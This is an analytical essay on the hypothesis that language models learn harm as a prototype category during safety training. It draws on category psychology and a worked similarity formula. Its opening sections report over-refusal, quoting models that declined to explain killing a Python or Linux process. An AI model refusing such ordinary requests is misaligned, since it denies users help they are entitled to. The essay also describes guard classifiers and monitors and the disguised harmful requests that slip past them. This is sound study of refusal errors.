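# Prototype effects in how language models learn harm, and the errors at the category's edges

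## Safety training and the prototype hypothesis

Developers use safety training to teach a language model to decline harmful requests and answer the others. The model learns from examples, and later requests never quite match them. "How can I kill a Python process?" is a routine question from a programmer whose program has frozen. A Python process is a running program written in the Python programming language, and *kill* is the standard command for ending it. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of test questions for chat models, contrasts this question with one about killing a person. Some models have refused the harmless version. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) quotes a fine-tuned copy of Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, declining to assist with "illegal or harmful activities". *Mistral 7B* (2023) reproduces an exchange in which a larger Llama 2 model would not explain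 how to kill a Linux process and urged respect for "the autonomy and security of other users' processes".

Suppose a person asks for help with a fraud in mild office language and never names the purpose. The request contains no alarming words, and a model may well answer it, though it deserves a refusal as much as a blunt version would. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) built a test around requests that have the same aim and differ only in how openly they state it.

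The prototype hypothesis is one explanation for both mistakes. It holds that a model learns harm during safety training as a graded category, organized around typical cases, and handles a new request according to how closely it resembles those cases. On this account, the model refuses the Python question because it resembles them and answers the politely worded fraud request because it doesn't. The term comes from the psychology of concepts, where a prototype is either one ideal member of a category or, on the more popular reading that *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) describes, a summary of the features its members tend to have. The hypothesis may be more appealing than the evidence warrants, since several other accounts predict the same two mistakes.

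### How models learn to refuse

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model has learned from a great deal of writing about crime, poison, cruelty and the law, but the prediction task doesn't require it to refuse requests. Developers train it to do that through supervised fine-tuning. They collect pairs of requests and replies, then adjust the model's parameters to make each reply more probable given its request. Ordinary requests are paired with helpful replies and harmful ones with refusals. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a small-scale version of this method in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, with 20,000 ordinary pairs and 1,000 harmful requests.

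A training pair of a request and a refusal doesn't mark which part of the request led to the refusal. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as customers. Making a video and the words "can you help me" are both harmless, but the training step ties the whole request to the refusal. Over many pairs, the model has to settle on something that the refused requests share. The prototype hypothesis is one of the competing accounts of what they share.

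*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides refusals into a stock apology and a reason. The apology is the same for fraud, weapons and harassment, whereas the reason can be specific to what was wrong with the request.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model now writes its own replies, a judge (often another language model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection did this for Beam, a model whose parameters anyone may download. Beam's judge passes a reply that answers a harmless request, refuses a harmful one, or steers a harmful one towards something safer. It fails refusals of harmless requests and answers to harmful ones. Harmful tasks outnumber harmless ones five to one in this training.

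Reflection's fine-tuning data mixed openly harmful requests with disguised ones and with harmless requests that look harmful. The team rebuilt the set in rounds, each time adding prompts that the latest version of the model had handled wrongly. Before reinforcement learning, it dropped the tasks that the fine-tuned model already handled reliably. A current model may therefore see many difficult cases in training, and any prototype of harm it forms need not resemble the most blatant requests. The fine-tuning replies came from a model that had been given Reflection's written safety policy. Reflection removed the policy before training Beam on those replies, so Beam learned from reasoning that follows the rules without seeing their text. It may therefore have learned something closer to a rule than to a typical case.

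Safety training can target responses between full compliance and outright refusal. OpenAI long trained its chat models to choose only between those two, depending on the user's intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) call that boundary brittle when intent is unclear and describe a newer method that also rewards safe partial answers.

### Two errors, and how researchers look for them

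Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Röttger and colleagues call it exaggerated safety, and Kim and Kim call it false refusal. Harmful compliance is answering a request that the model should have refused. A model can avoid harmful compliance by refusing everything or avoid over-refusal by answering everything, so both errors must be counted to judge whether it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Both counts also depend on correct labels. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier, warns that safety labels are subjective and that some apparent mistakes are disagreements about the label.

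A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, which represents the text up to that point. Researchers can also study these states directly. They can measure how close the hidden states of two requests are, average the states of a hundred harmful requests, or alter a state and see whether the reply changes. Because the result can depend on which token's state is used, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole input, which comes after the formatting marks that close the user's turn. This paper and others use such states to compute a harm reading, a score for how harmful the request appears at a given token.

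Many deployed systems add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. The one in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) checks a request before the main model receives it, while the one in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) labels both the request and the reply. Some guards also have a middle label. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, describes one that can label a request "controversial". Guard models are useful evidence because they also learn harm from labelled examples but only classify, so their errors cannot come from a habit of apologising.

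Some monitors read the main model's hidden states instead of the text. Karne's version of Latent Guard, a method from Zhao and colleagues, scores a request by its similarity to the average hidden state of 100 harmful prompts, minus its similarity to the average of 100 harmless ones. This is effectively a prototype classifier, but researchers designed it, and the model's own refusals may work quite differently.

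### Four claims that can come apart

The hypothesis bundles together four claims, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence for all.

1. The gradient: refusal becomes less likely as a harmful request becomes less typical.
2. The centre: the model's category of harm has a central or average case, with which it compares new requests.
3. The origin: safety training put that centre there, and pretraining did not.
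4. The errors: over-refusal and harmful compliance both follow from comparison with the centre.

The typicality gradient is the easiest prediction to test but the weakest evidence for the hypothesis, because almost any learner does better on cases like those it has practised. A proper test needs a measure of typicality that does not depend on refusal, because if "typical" just means "the sort of thing models refuse", the claim is true by definition.

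A model with no central prototype of harm would also refuse familiar harms more often than strange ones if it compared each request with thousands of separate training cases. A single prototype for all harm is a much stronger claim than separate prototypes for fraud, weapons and harassment, and evidence for several would still support a weaker version of the hypothesis.

Even if the harm category has a prototype at its centre, safety training may not have created it. A base model can learn to group requests by harm during pretraining, so safety training may only attach refusal to an existing category. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) follows a model through its training to separate what pretraining supplies from what later training adds.

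The prototype hypothesis predicts that models will refuse harmless requests near the centre of the harm category and answer harmful ones far from it. A model that refused too often across all kinds of requests would not support the hypothesis.

None of the four requires graded membership, the stronger claim that a request can belong to the category of harm only partly. The politely worded fraud is an atypical case of harm, but it is still fully harmful.

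### Rival accounts

Four other accounts also predict errors on both sides.

- A shortcut through surface cues: the model responds to words, topics or phrasings that often accompany harmful requests, whatever the request means, a fault that Röttger and colleagues call lexical overfitting and that Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, set out to measure word by word.
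- Comparison with stored exemplars: the model has no centre and responds to a request's closeness to many particular training cases, an idea close to the analysis of Lu and colleagues, in which each refused example makes refusal of another request more likely in proportion to their similarity.
- A rule applied with noise: the model has learned something like the written policy and sometimes misreads the request or misapplies the rule.
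- Sound knowledge that goes unused: the model represents harm well enough, but the decision to refuse draws on only part of that knowledge, or on something else, as Zhao and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson argue in different ways.

These accounts overlap more than their names suggest. If a prototype is a summary of weighted features, and those features are words, then the prototype and cue accounts are the same. Rewording a request without changing its meaning can distinguish them, since this should barely affect a category built on meaning but should affect one built on a list of cues. A request that closely matches one odd training case but looks nothing like the average one can distinguish the exemplar account from the prototype account. If the model follows a rule, errors should cluster where the rule is hard to apply, so the model should refuse a strange request that clearly violates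 it. If the model has knowledge it doesn't use, it would correctly judge how harmful a request is but still give the wrong reply. Different accounts may also hold for different kinds of request, since a model could rely on single words for slurs and on something like a policy for medical questions.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Training experiments give the most direct evidence about causes, because the experimenter chooses the examples. Xue and colleagues remove the harmful part of a training request, then rewrite the harmless remainder in three steps, each less like the original, to measure how refusal changes as similarity falls. Kim and Kim keep the requests fixed and vary only the refusals, training on the stock refusal phrase alone, the reason for refusing alone, or both. The main weakness of these experiments is their small scale, since they mostly use models of seven to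 nine billion parameters, compared with Beam's 501 billion, and Kim and Kim's safety set has 256 examples.

The natural way to test the origin claim is to compare stages of training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) covers twelve released versions of OLMo 3, an openly documented model, from the base model through fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. The versions differ in both data and training method, so a change between two of them is hard to attribute to either. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) instead compares models with identical later training but a different final stretch of pretraining. A more direct approach is to ask a base model the Python question, as *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) does. A helpful answer would show that the model lacks the habit of refusing, but the model might still have the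 category without using it.

Refusal benchmarks show which requests a model refuses and which it answers. XSTest contains 250 harmless questions of ten kinds, including homonyms, figures of speech and violence in video games, and 200 harmful contrasts made with the smallest possible edits. A matched pair, two requests alike in topic and form of which only one is harmful, can show that a model refuses both or answers both, but not why. An unexplained refusal of the Python question fits both the prototype account, because the question is close to typical harm, and the cue account, because it contains a violent word.

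Karne worded each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, and language models and human annotators checked that the aim stayed the same. This isolates the effect of wording but is a weaker test of typicality, because a blunt request for an unheard-of kind of harm is explicit without being typical. Borderline requests, on which people disagree, offer another check. A model's refusal rate may rise smoothly with human ratings of harm, or it may jump at some point, as it would under a sharp rule.

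Measurements inside models come closest to testing the claim about a centre, but they are easy to overinterpret. Any collection of hidden states has an average, whether or not the model uses it. Interventions give stronger evidence because they test what the model's decision depends on, not just what a researcher can detect. Reblitz-Richardson copies part of the hidden state from one request of a matched pair into the other and measures how much of the refusal transfers.

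Developers' reports on released models show whether either error persists after full-scale training with written policies and explicit reasoning. These reports seldom isolate a cause, because a new release tends to change the data, model size and reward together.

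## Experiments on how people form categories

For a long time, most theories held that an item belonged to a category if it had every feature on a short list, and that all members belonged equally. In the early 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch began to test this view against the way people use ordinary words. Rosch (1973), in *On the internal structure of perceptual and semantic categories*, argued that members differ in how close they are to the best examples of their category, and that these differences affect how people learn the category and think with it.

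### Better and worse examples

Rosch (1975), in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, gave students lists of 50 to 60 items from each of ten common categories, such as fruit, tools and furniture. The students rated how well each item fitted their idea or image of the category, from 1 for a very good example to 7 for a very poor one. The instructions used dogs as an example. A retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese is less so, regardless of which one a person would rather own. The 209 raters agreed closely. When Rosch split them randomly into two halves, the average ratings of the halves correlated at 0.97 or higher, where 1 is perfect agreement. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of the raters gave the top item a 1.

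Typicality ratings also predict behaviour. In her 1973 experiment, Rosch timed people as they checked sentences like "a robin is a bird", and they confirmed those about typical members faster. *Associative and Similarity-based Processes in Categorization Decisions* describes similar advantages for typical items across many kinds of mental tasks.

Familiarity plays some part in typicality, since most people see more robins than penguins. But the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* gives a counterexample. Its author sees rugs and tables every day, yet a table is much more typical as furniture.

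Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tried to explain prototype effects by the features that members of a category share. They drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the things a word refers to may have no feature common to all of them, but resemble each other through overlapping features, as relatives do. For example, one item might have features A and B, the next B and C, and the next C and D.

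To test this, Rosch and Mervis took 20 items from each of six categories, ranging from very typical to very untypical. Each of 400 students received six items and had a minute and a half per item to write down its attributes, so 20 people described every item. Rosch and Mervis scored each attribute by the number of items in the category that had it, then added up each item's scores. An item with a high total shares many attributes with the rest of its category. The order of the items by total was nearly the same as their order by typicality ratings, which came from other people.

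| Category | Correlation between shared attributes and typicality | Attributes common to the five most typical items | Attributes common to the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

Four of the six categories had only one attribute that applied to all 20 items, and the other two had none. For fruit, that attribute was "you eat it", which is also true of many other things. Rosch and Mervis suggested that people feel sure a definition exists, even when they can't produce one, because they think of the best examples, which have a lot in common, and assume that the rest are the same.

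The list of weapons shows that typicality does not measure danger. Guns, knives and swords ranked highest. Poison ranked sixteenth out of 20, below icepicks and fists, and words ranked eighteenth, above a foot and a screwdriver. Poison can be as deadly as a sword, but it shares few attributes with swords and guns.

Typical members also have weaker ties to other categories. Rosch and Mervis asked another 400 students to name three categories for each item, and the more typical an item was, the more clearly the expected category dominated the answers. These findings were still only correlations, because the students had learned the categories long before. Rosch and Mervis therefore built artificial categories out of letter strings and controlled how much the members overlapped. When a string shared more with its own category and less with other categories, people learned it more easily, identified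 it faster, and rated it as a better example.

Rosch and Mervis presented family resemblance as a description of how categories are structured, not as an account of what happens in the mind. Someone could produce the same typicality ratings by storing an average member, a list of weighted features, or many individual cases with no summary.

### The average and the remembered cases

The best-known evidence that people store an average of a category's examples predates Rosch's work. Posner and Keele (1968) made distorted copies of a few random nine-dot patterns by shifting the dots. People learned to sort the copies into groups without ever seeing the originals. In a later test, they sorted the originals about as well as the copies they had practised on, and better than new copies. People also forget the practised copies faster than the originals. They seem to have worked out an average from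 the copies and stored it.

That inference is weaker than it seems. The original pattern resembles all of its copies fairly closely, whereas two copies can be quite different from each other. A person who remembered only the copies, and sorted each new pattern by its total similarity to them, would also classify the original well. Computer simulations that store only individual past cases reproduce both people's success with the unseen original and the difference in forgetting.

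Medin and Schaffer (1978) therefore designed categories on which the two theories disagree. Their figures varied on four features, such as size and colour, with two values each, so four digits describe each figure. Category A contained 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111. Category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. In each position, most members of A have a 1, so the centre of the category is 1111. 1110 matches that centre on three features and 1010 on only two, so a prototype theory predicts that people will find 1110 easier.

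The exemplar theory, which compares a figure with individual cases, predicts the opposite. The figure 1010 differs by one feature from two other members of A, and by at least two features from every member of B. The figure 1110 differs by one feature from only one other member of A but from two members of B, so it is easy to mistake for a member of B. People made fewer errors with 1010, as the theory predicts.

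Nosofsky (1986) gave this theory a more general mathematical form. In his model, people compare a new item with stored cases and give more attention to the features that are useful for the task, so two figures can count as alike for one task and different for another. With suitable attention weights, he could use how often people mistook one figure for another to predict how they would sort the figures into categories.

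These experiments show that people can categorize without a stored average, but not that they never use one. Nine figures are easy to memorize individually with repeated practice, and most everyday categories are far larger. People may well use both kinds of knowledge. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton (1998) discusses experiments by Rips and Collins on groups whose members cluster around two values, such as the heights of a class of fifth graders and their fathers. Participants judged a person of middling height to be more typical of such a group, because that height is closest to its average, but they thought a person whose height was near one of the two peaks was more likely to belong to it. Hampton points out that exemplar models predict the judgements about belonging but not the ones about typicality.

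### Borderline items and odd numbers

None of this shows that something can partly belong to a category. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, came closer to testing that. They asked 30 Princeton students to make yes-or-no decisions about 540 pairs, such as whether an apple is a fruit, then repeat all the decisions in a second session. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were. The students making the decisions agreed with one another, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about moderately typical items, such as bookends. Individuals also changed their own answers between sessions, up to 22% of the time according to *Nature of Categories*.

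McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, meaning sets without a clear line between members and non-members. Disagreement between people is weak evidence for this, because each person could have a sharp boundary in a slightly different place. People's self-contradictions are stronger evidence, but they could also occur if one person's sharp boundary moved a little between sessions, so that bookends fell on different sides of it.

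Typicality ratings turned out to be worse evidence than yes-or-no votes that category membership is graded. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated Rosch's rating and timing experiments with four of the usual categories (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four that have definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). People gave graded ratings in all eight categories, even though a whole number is either odd or not. Adults will, for instance, call 400 a better even number than 798. People also confirmed the better examples faster in the defined categories, as they did in the usual ones.

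To test whether the participants were confused about numbers, Armstrong and colleagues asked a new group whether membership in each category is a matter of degree. This group judged that being an odd number is not, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. Graded typicality is therefore not evidence of graded membership, since people will give graded answers on a scale from 1 to 7 whether or not the category has degrees.

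Armstrong and colleagues outlined a dual theory to explain this, in which a concept has a core that determines what belongs to it and a separate procedure for recognizing instances quickly. The core of *grandmother* is being the mother of a parent. White hair and home-made biscuits help people recognize a grandmother, but they don't make someone a grandmother. Rosch's results would then be about recognition and would leave open what determines membership.

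Hampton conceded that few theorists would want to explain defined terms such as *triangle* or *prime number* by a prototype. He defended prototypes for the everyday concepts that people find much harder to define. In his model, a person holds a description of the average or ideal member of a category, judges how similar an item is to it, and says the item belongs if the similarity passes a threshold. The description can include hidden features such as parentage or function, so the comparison need not be about looks. Because the same comparison determines both how typical people rate an item and whether they say it belongs, an item that is more typical than another should never be less likely to be judged a member.

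He tested this prediction on McCloskey and Glucksberg's published data, which suited the test because one group had rated typicality and another had voted on membership. Across 482 items in 17 categories, typicality alone predicted about 86% of the variation in the share of yes votes. Easy cases raise this figure, since almost nobody considers a car an animal. But even among the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people accepted, the predicted and actual shares correlated at 0.85. The fit was almost perfect for birds and much looser for fish.

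Thirty-six items were exceptions, getting more or fewer votes than their typicality predicted. Whales, porpoises and seals got fewer votes as fish, while tomatoes and olives got more as fruit. Hampton asked 20 students at the University of Chicago to judge the items again, marking any that were unfamiliar and any that belonged, or failed to belong, only "technically speaking". He traced the exceptions partly to unfamiliarity, which lowers typicality ratings but not votes, and partly to loose association, which makes orange juice seem like a typical fruit. The rest came from conflicts between how an item looks and what it is.

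Whales are a difficult case for prototype theory because they look like fish, but many people know they aren't. Hampton suggested that people may give appearance more weight when they rate typicality than when they decide on membership. On this account, similarity can still underlie both judgements, but typicality ratings become an unreliable guide to membership wherever people know something that they couldn't tell from appearance.

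Rips (1989) challenged the link between similarity and category membership. He asked people to imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest quarter (the American coin) and the smallest pizza they could think of. Over a series of such questions, 63% put the object in the category that varies more, such as pizza, while 69% found it more similar to the category that varies less, such as the quarter. Hampton replied that the two categories can have different thresholds for membership. An object must closely resemble a typical quarter to count as a quarter, but it can differ a lot from a typical pizza and still count as a pizza.

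Rips also described a bird-like creature that toxic chemicals had turned into something like an insect. People found the result more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. Hampton criticized the design but accepted that invented cases of this kind may break the usual link between similarity and category membership. In his own experiments, however, he described an animal that was born to two zebras but, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of the participants said that it was really a zebra, although most people know that zebras have zebras for offspring. People who know a deeper principle do not always apply it when the item looks wrong.

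### Similarity in spite of a rule

It is unclear what the rule is in the zebra judgements, but Allen and Brooks (1991) told participants which rule to use. Participants classified drawings of imaginary animals as builders or diggers. In one version, an animal was a builder if it had at least two of three features (six legs, an angular body, spots) and a digger otherwise. Participants practised on eight animals and then classified eight new ones. Each new animal was identical to a practised one except that it had gained or lost its spots.

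The change left some animals in the same category as their twins and moved the rest into the other category. People were slower or less accurate with animals whose twins belonged to the other category, although someone who only counted features should find both kinds equally easy.

Allen's doctoral thesis, *Episodic Specialization of Classification Rules*, describes the effect in more detail. People usually noticed their mistakes at once, so they had not given up the rule. The effect remained even when they concentrated on accuracy and took much longer to answer. When asked what had caused their errors, fewer than half considered the resemblance to earlier animals. Practice may even strengthen the effect, because it supplies more remembered cases. But people could control it when past experience conflicted with the rule on nearly all the items, and it didn't occur when Allen replaced the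 pictures with written lists of features.

Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, found two flaws in the original design. First, some animals had all three of their category's features, so any two checks were enough to classify them, and these easy animals never had a misleading twin. Second, a person who checked the features in the order the rule stated them could classify the animals with helpful twins after two checks, but needed three for those with misleading twins. The animals with misleading twins might therefore have been harder to classify for reasons that had nothing to do with memory.

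Thibaut and Gelaes corrected for both flaws and repeated the experiment with 24 students, who had the rule on a sheet of paper in front of them throughout. The effect disappeared. It returned in a second experiment, where the new animals looked more like their twins, and again in a third, where the animals were split into separate parts. The researchers concluded that people are misled only when a new item looks very similar to an old one.

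That result is narrower than the original experiment seemed to give, but still important. People can be misled by a near copy of a remembered case even when the rule is in plain sight. This effect depends on similarity to a particular exemplar. These experiments give no reason to think that a general resemblance to the centre of a category can override a rule in the same way, and Allen's result with written lists casts doubt on how far the effect extends beyond pictures.

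### Lies and harm

In *Prototype Semantics*, Coleman and Kay (1981) extended the approach from categories like birds and furniture to a moral one, the word *lie*. In their analysis, a full lie has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight stories covering every combination of these elements, and people judged how far the speaker in each had lied. A guest who politely praises a dull party, without expecting to be believed, says something false but isn't trying to deceive. A man who wants to mislead his friend but has his facts wrong may accidentally tell the truth.

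Coleman and Kay then compared stories that differed in two elements to see which mattered more. The speaker's disbelief mattered most, the intention to deceive second, and actual falsity least. According to hellog (2016), a Japanese blog on the history of English that quotes the paper, people differ over where lying begins but broadly agree on what a clear lie is and on how far a given statement departs from it.

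This fits a prototype with weighted features, but it also fits a definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most widely accepted definition of lying requires the speaker to disbelieve the statement and to intend that someone else believe it, but doesn't require the statement to be false. Those two conditions counted most in the stories. A defender of definitions can therefore hold that disbelief and intent decide what is a lie, and that falsity is only a common feature of lies, as white hair is of grandmothers. Graded scores can't refute this, because people give graded scores to odd numbers too.

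*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) offers the nearest thing to a prototype theory of harm. It defines harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable victim. Its opening example is a sentence with an invented verb: "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers condemn the man without knowing what gishing is, because the sentence includes an agent, an intention and a suffering child. Schein and Gray call this pattern a fuzzy template. They predict that the more closely an act seems to match this template, the more immoral people will find it, on a scale that runs from overspending through speeding and theft to murder.

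Harm in this theory is perceived harm, which people see intuitively, rather than objective harm. People in different cultures can see corporations, gods or conspiracies as agents, and future generations or the environment as victims. Schein and Gray also think the influence runs in both directions, so that people who already consider an act wrong come to see a victim in it. In their account, moral judgement also involves a broken norm and negative feeling. If they are right about the template, damage that has no visible victim, or that nobody clearly intended, will be an atypical case of harm however large it is.

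Their critics deny that all moral judgement comes down to harm. Jonathan Haidt and others point to acts that people condemn even though nobody seems to get hurt, such as incest between consenting adults. On their view, people condemn the act first and look for harm afterwards to justify themselves. In *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, Pizarro and Tannenbaum admired the simplicity of an earlier version of the theory but doubted that it could account for several recent findings about moral judgement. *Morals and harm*, a 2016 letter to the British psychology magazine The Psychologist, objected that disputes about abortion are mostly about principles and rights, and that asking who gets hurt doesn't settle them.

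Schein and Gray reply that researchers decided the disputed acts were harmless, while participants see substantial harm in them. This reply makes the theory hard to refute. If condemning an act leads people to perceive harm in it, Haidt's account also predicts that people will perceive harm in whatever they condemn. It is much easier to defend the more modest claim that a deliberate injury to a vulnerable victim is the typical moral wrong. Schein and Gray note that even their opponents accept that harm explains the most typical and universal moral judgements.

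### What human labels pass on

People who label examples as harmful or harmless bring these habits to the task. If a model learns to reproduce their labels as accurately as it can, its estimate should fall between harmful and harmless where the labellers split 60 to 40, as they might over a moral case as borderline as the bookends. The model would then have a graded category because it had accurately copied the human one, not because of a fault in its training.

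A model trained on people's labels would copy their votes on what belongs in a category, not their ratings of how typical each example is. People find 798 a poor example of an even number but still label it as even, so the model would classify it correctly. Likewise, an unusual case of harm that everybody recognizes as harmful would get the right label. Faithful copying can therefore explain a model's hesitation over borderline cases much better than its mistakes over clear ones. Those mistakes may instead come from errors by the labellers, like those people made when sorting builders and diggers if a new animal closely resembled an old one, or from the model relying on a resemblance that the labellers ignored.

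## How similarity to typical cases produces both errors

A model can make both errors even if every label in its training data is correct. We can see how by writing the prototype hypothesis as a formula and applying it to a lopsided set of examples.

Treat each request as a point in a space where similar requests lie close together. The requests that training paired with refusals have an average position, which is one centre, and the answered requests have another. For a new request, dR is the squared distance to the refused centre and dA is the squared distance to the answered centre. The probability of a refusal is then:

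P(refuse) = exp(−c·dR) / [exp(−c·dR) + exp(−c·dA)]

The exponential function, exp, makes each term shrink quickly as the distance grows, at a rate set by the constant c. A request equally far from both centres has a probability of 0.5. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) used this rule, without the constant, to recognize new classes of images from a few examples of each, measuring distances in a space learned by a neural network.

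The exemplar version has no centres and adds up similarity over individual cases:

P(refuse) = SR / (SR + SA)

SR is the sum of exp(−c·d) over the refused training cases, where d is the squared distance from the new request to each case, and SA is the same sum over the answered cases. Similarity falls so steeply with distance that the closest cases contribute most of the sum, as *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* explains. According to *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018), prototype and exemplar theories differ only in how many points represent a category. A model with one centre for fraud and another for weapons would fall between the two.

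### A worked example

Suppose a request has only two scores, each from 0 to 1, one for how alarming its wording is and one for how much real harm an answer would do. This is a drastic simplification, since a real model uses thousands of numbers and has to infer the harm from the text. In the training data, harmful requests are mostly bluntly worded and harmless ones mostly mildly worded. The refused cases centre on (0.9, 0.8) and the answered cases on (0.1, 0.2), and c is 10.

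A harmless but alarming request, such as the one about killing a Python process, might score (0.95, 0.05). Its squared distance is 0.05² + 0.75² = 0.565 to the refused centre and 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 to the answered centre. The refused centre is closer, so the formula gives a refusal probability of 0.86. A harmful but quiet request, such as the fraud in mild office language, might score (0.05, 0.95). The two distances swap, so the refusal probability is 0.14.

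Now suppose the developer doubles the refused cases by adding quiet harmful ones at (0.1, 0.8), and adds the same number of alarming harmless cases at (0.9, 0.2). The centres move to (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.2). They now have the same wording score, so wording no longer affects the decision. The probabilities become about 0.005 for the harmless request and 0.995 for the harmful one.

| Request | Wording, harm | Refusal probability, original data | With five refused cases for each answered one | With balanced cases added |
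|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and typical | 0.9, 0.8 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.97 |
| Harmless but alarming | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.005 |
| Harmful but quiet | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.995 |
| Harmless and typical | 0.1, 0.2 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.03 |

The fourth column shows why extra refusals of the same kind don't solve the problem. It uses a version of the rule, also in Snell and colleagues' paper, that multiplies each term by how common its class is. With five refused cases for each answered one, the model catches the quiet fraud more often but also refuses the Python question more often. Changing the ratio reduces one error but increases the other, while adding different kinds of cases reduces both.

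Balancing slightly lowers the model's confidence that the typical harmful request is harmful, from near certainty to 0.97, because the request's alarming wording no longer counts as evidence. Outside a balanced training set, alarming words are probably some evidence of harm, so a model that ignores them completely discards useful information.

If every training case sits at the point given for its group, the exemplar formula produces the same numbers throughout the table. The example therefore shows that similarity can cause both errors, but not whether the similarity is to a centre or to stored cases.

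### The same errors without a prototype

The rule is simpler than it looks. The logarithm of the odds of refusal is c × (dA − dR), and when the two squared distances are written out, the squared terms for the request cancel. For the original data, this leaves a weighted sum:

16 × wording + 12 × harm − 14

The model is more likely to refuse than to answer when the sum is positive. The sum is 1.8 for the Python question and −1.8 for the quiet fraud. The boundary between refusing and answering is a straight line, and wording affects the sum more than harm does because the centres are further apart in wording (0.8) than in harm (0.6). After balancing, the sum becomes 12 × harm − 6. Snell and colleagues show that the rule reduces to a linear classifier however many features there are.

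The equivalence depends on treating both groups as equally spread out. A prototype model that gives each category its own spread can draw curved boundaries (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020, *Capturing human categorization of natural images*). An exemplar model with enough stored cases can draw almost any boundary.

An ordinary linear classifier adjusts its weights until they separate the training cases, without ever computing an average. Many lines would separate the two original groups, and a standard choice is the one that leaves the widest gap on both sides. If the cases sit exactly at the two centres, that line crosses the segment between them at its midpoint and at a right angle, which is also where the prototype rule puts its boundary. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) cites a theorem that the usual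 training method tends towards such a widest-gap solution when a linear classifier can separate the data. A linear classifier trained on the same lopsided examples would therefore also refuse the Python question and answer the quiet fraud, and balanced data would correct it in the same way. So neither the two errors nor their disappearance after balancing proves that a model uses a prototype.

The formula also makes refusal most certain beyond the refused centre, in the direction away from the answered cases, rather than at the typical refused case. A request at the centre scores 10 on the weighted sum, while a more extreme one at (1, 1) scores 14. People may do something similar. *Extrapolation Under Caricatured Representations* (Silliman and Kurtz, 2021) describes a robust tendency for learners of contrasting categories to form caricatures, or extreme points, that help tell the categories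 apart.

A model could instead have only one centre, for harm, and refuse any request similar enough to it. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* uses formulas of this kind for tasks in which people learn one category and reject everything else. Under that rule, the model would become less likely to refuse as requests became more extreme than the centre, which seems implausible for harm. If the prototype hypothesis is right, the version with two contrasting centres is probably better.

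### Shortcuts in lopsided data

The example is a simple case of what machine learning researchers call shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it had learned the positions instead of the shapes, so it did no better than chance when the positions changed.

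At least three rules would have sorted the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on new pictures from the same source would not show which rule the model had learned, because all three still work. Similarly, in the worked example's original data, a cut-off of 0.5 on either wording or harm sorts the two groups perfectly. A developer who tested the model on more requests of the same two kinds would see a perfect score under either rule.

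Geirhos and colleagues trace the problem partly to how classifiers are trained. Training rewards any feature that separates the classes, and doesn't require the network to learn what a typical member looks like. A network may recognize cows in fields but miss a cow on a beach because it learned to rely on grass. More data doesn't necessarily help, since large datasets can have the same bias.

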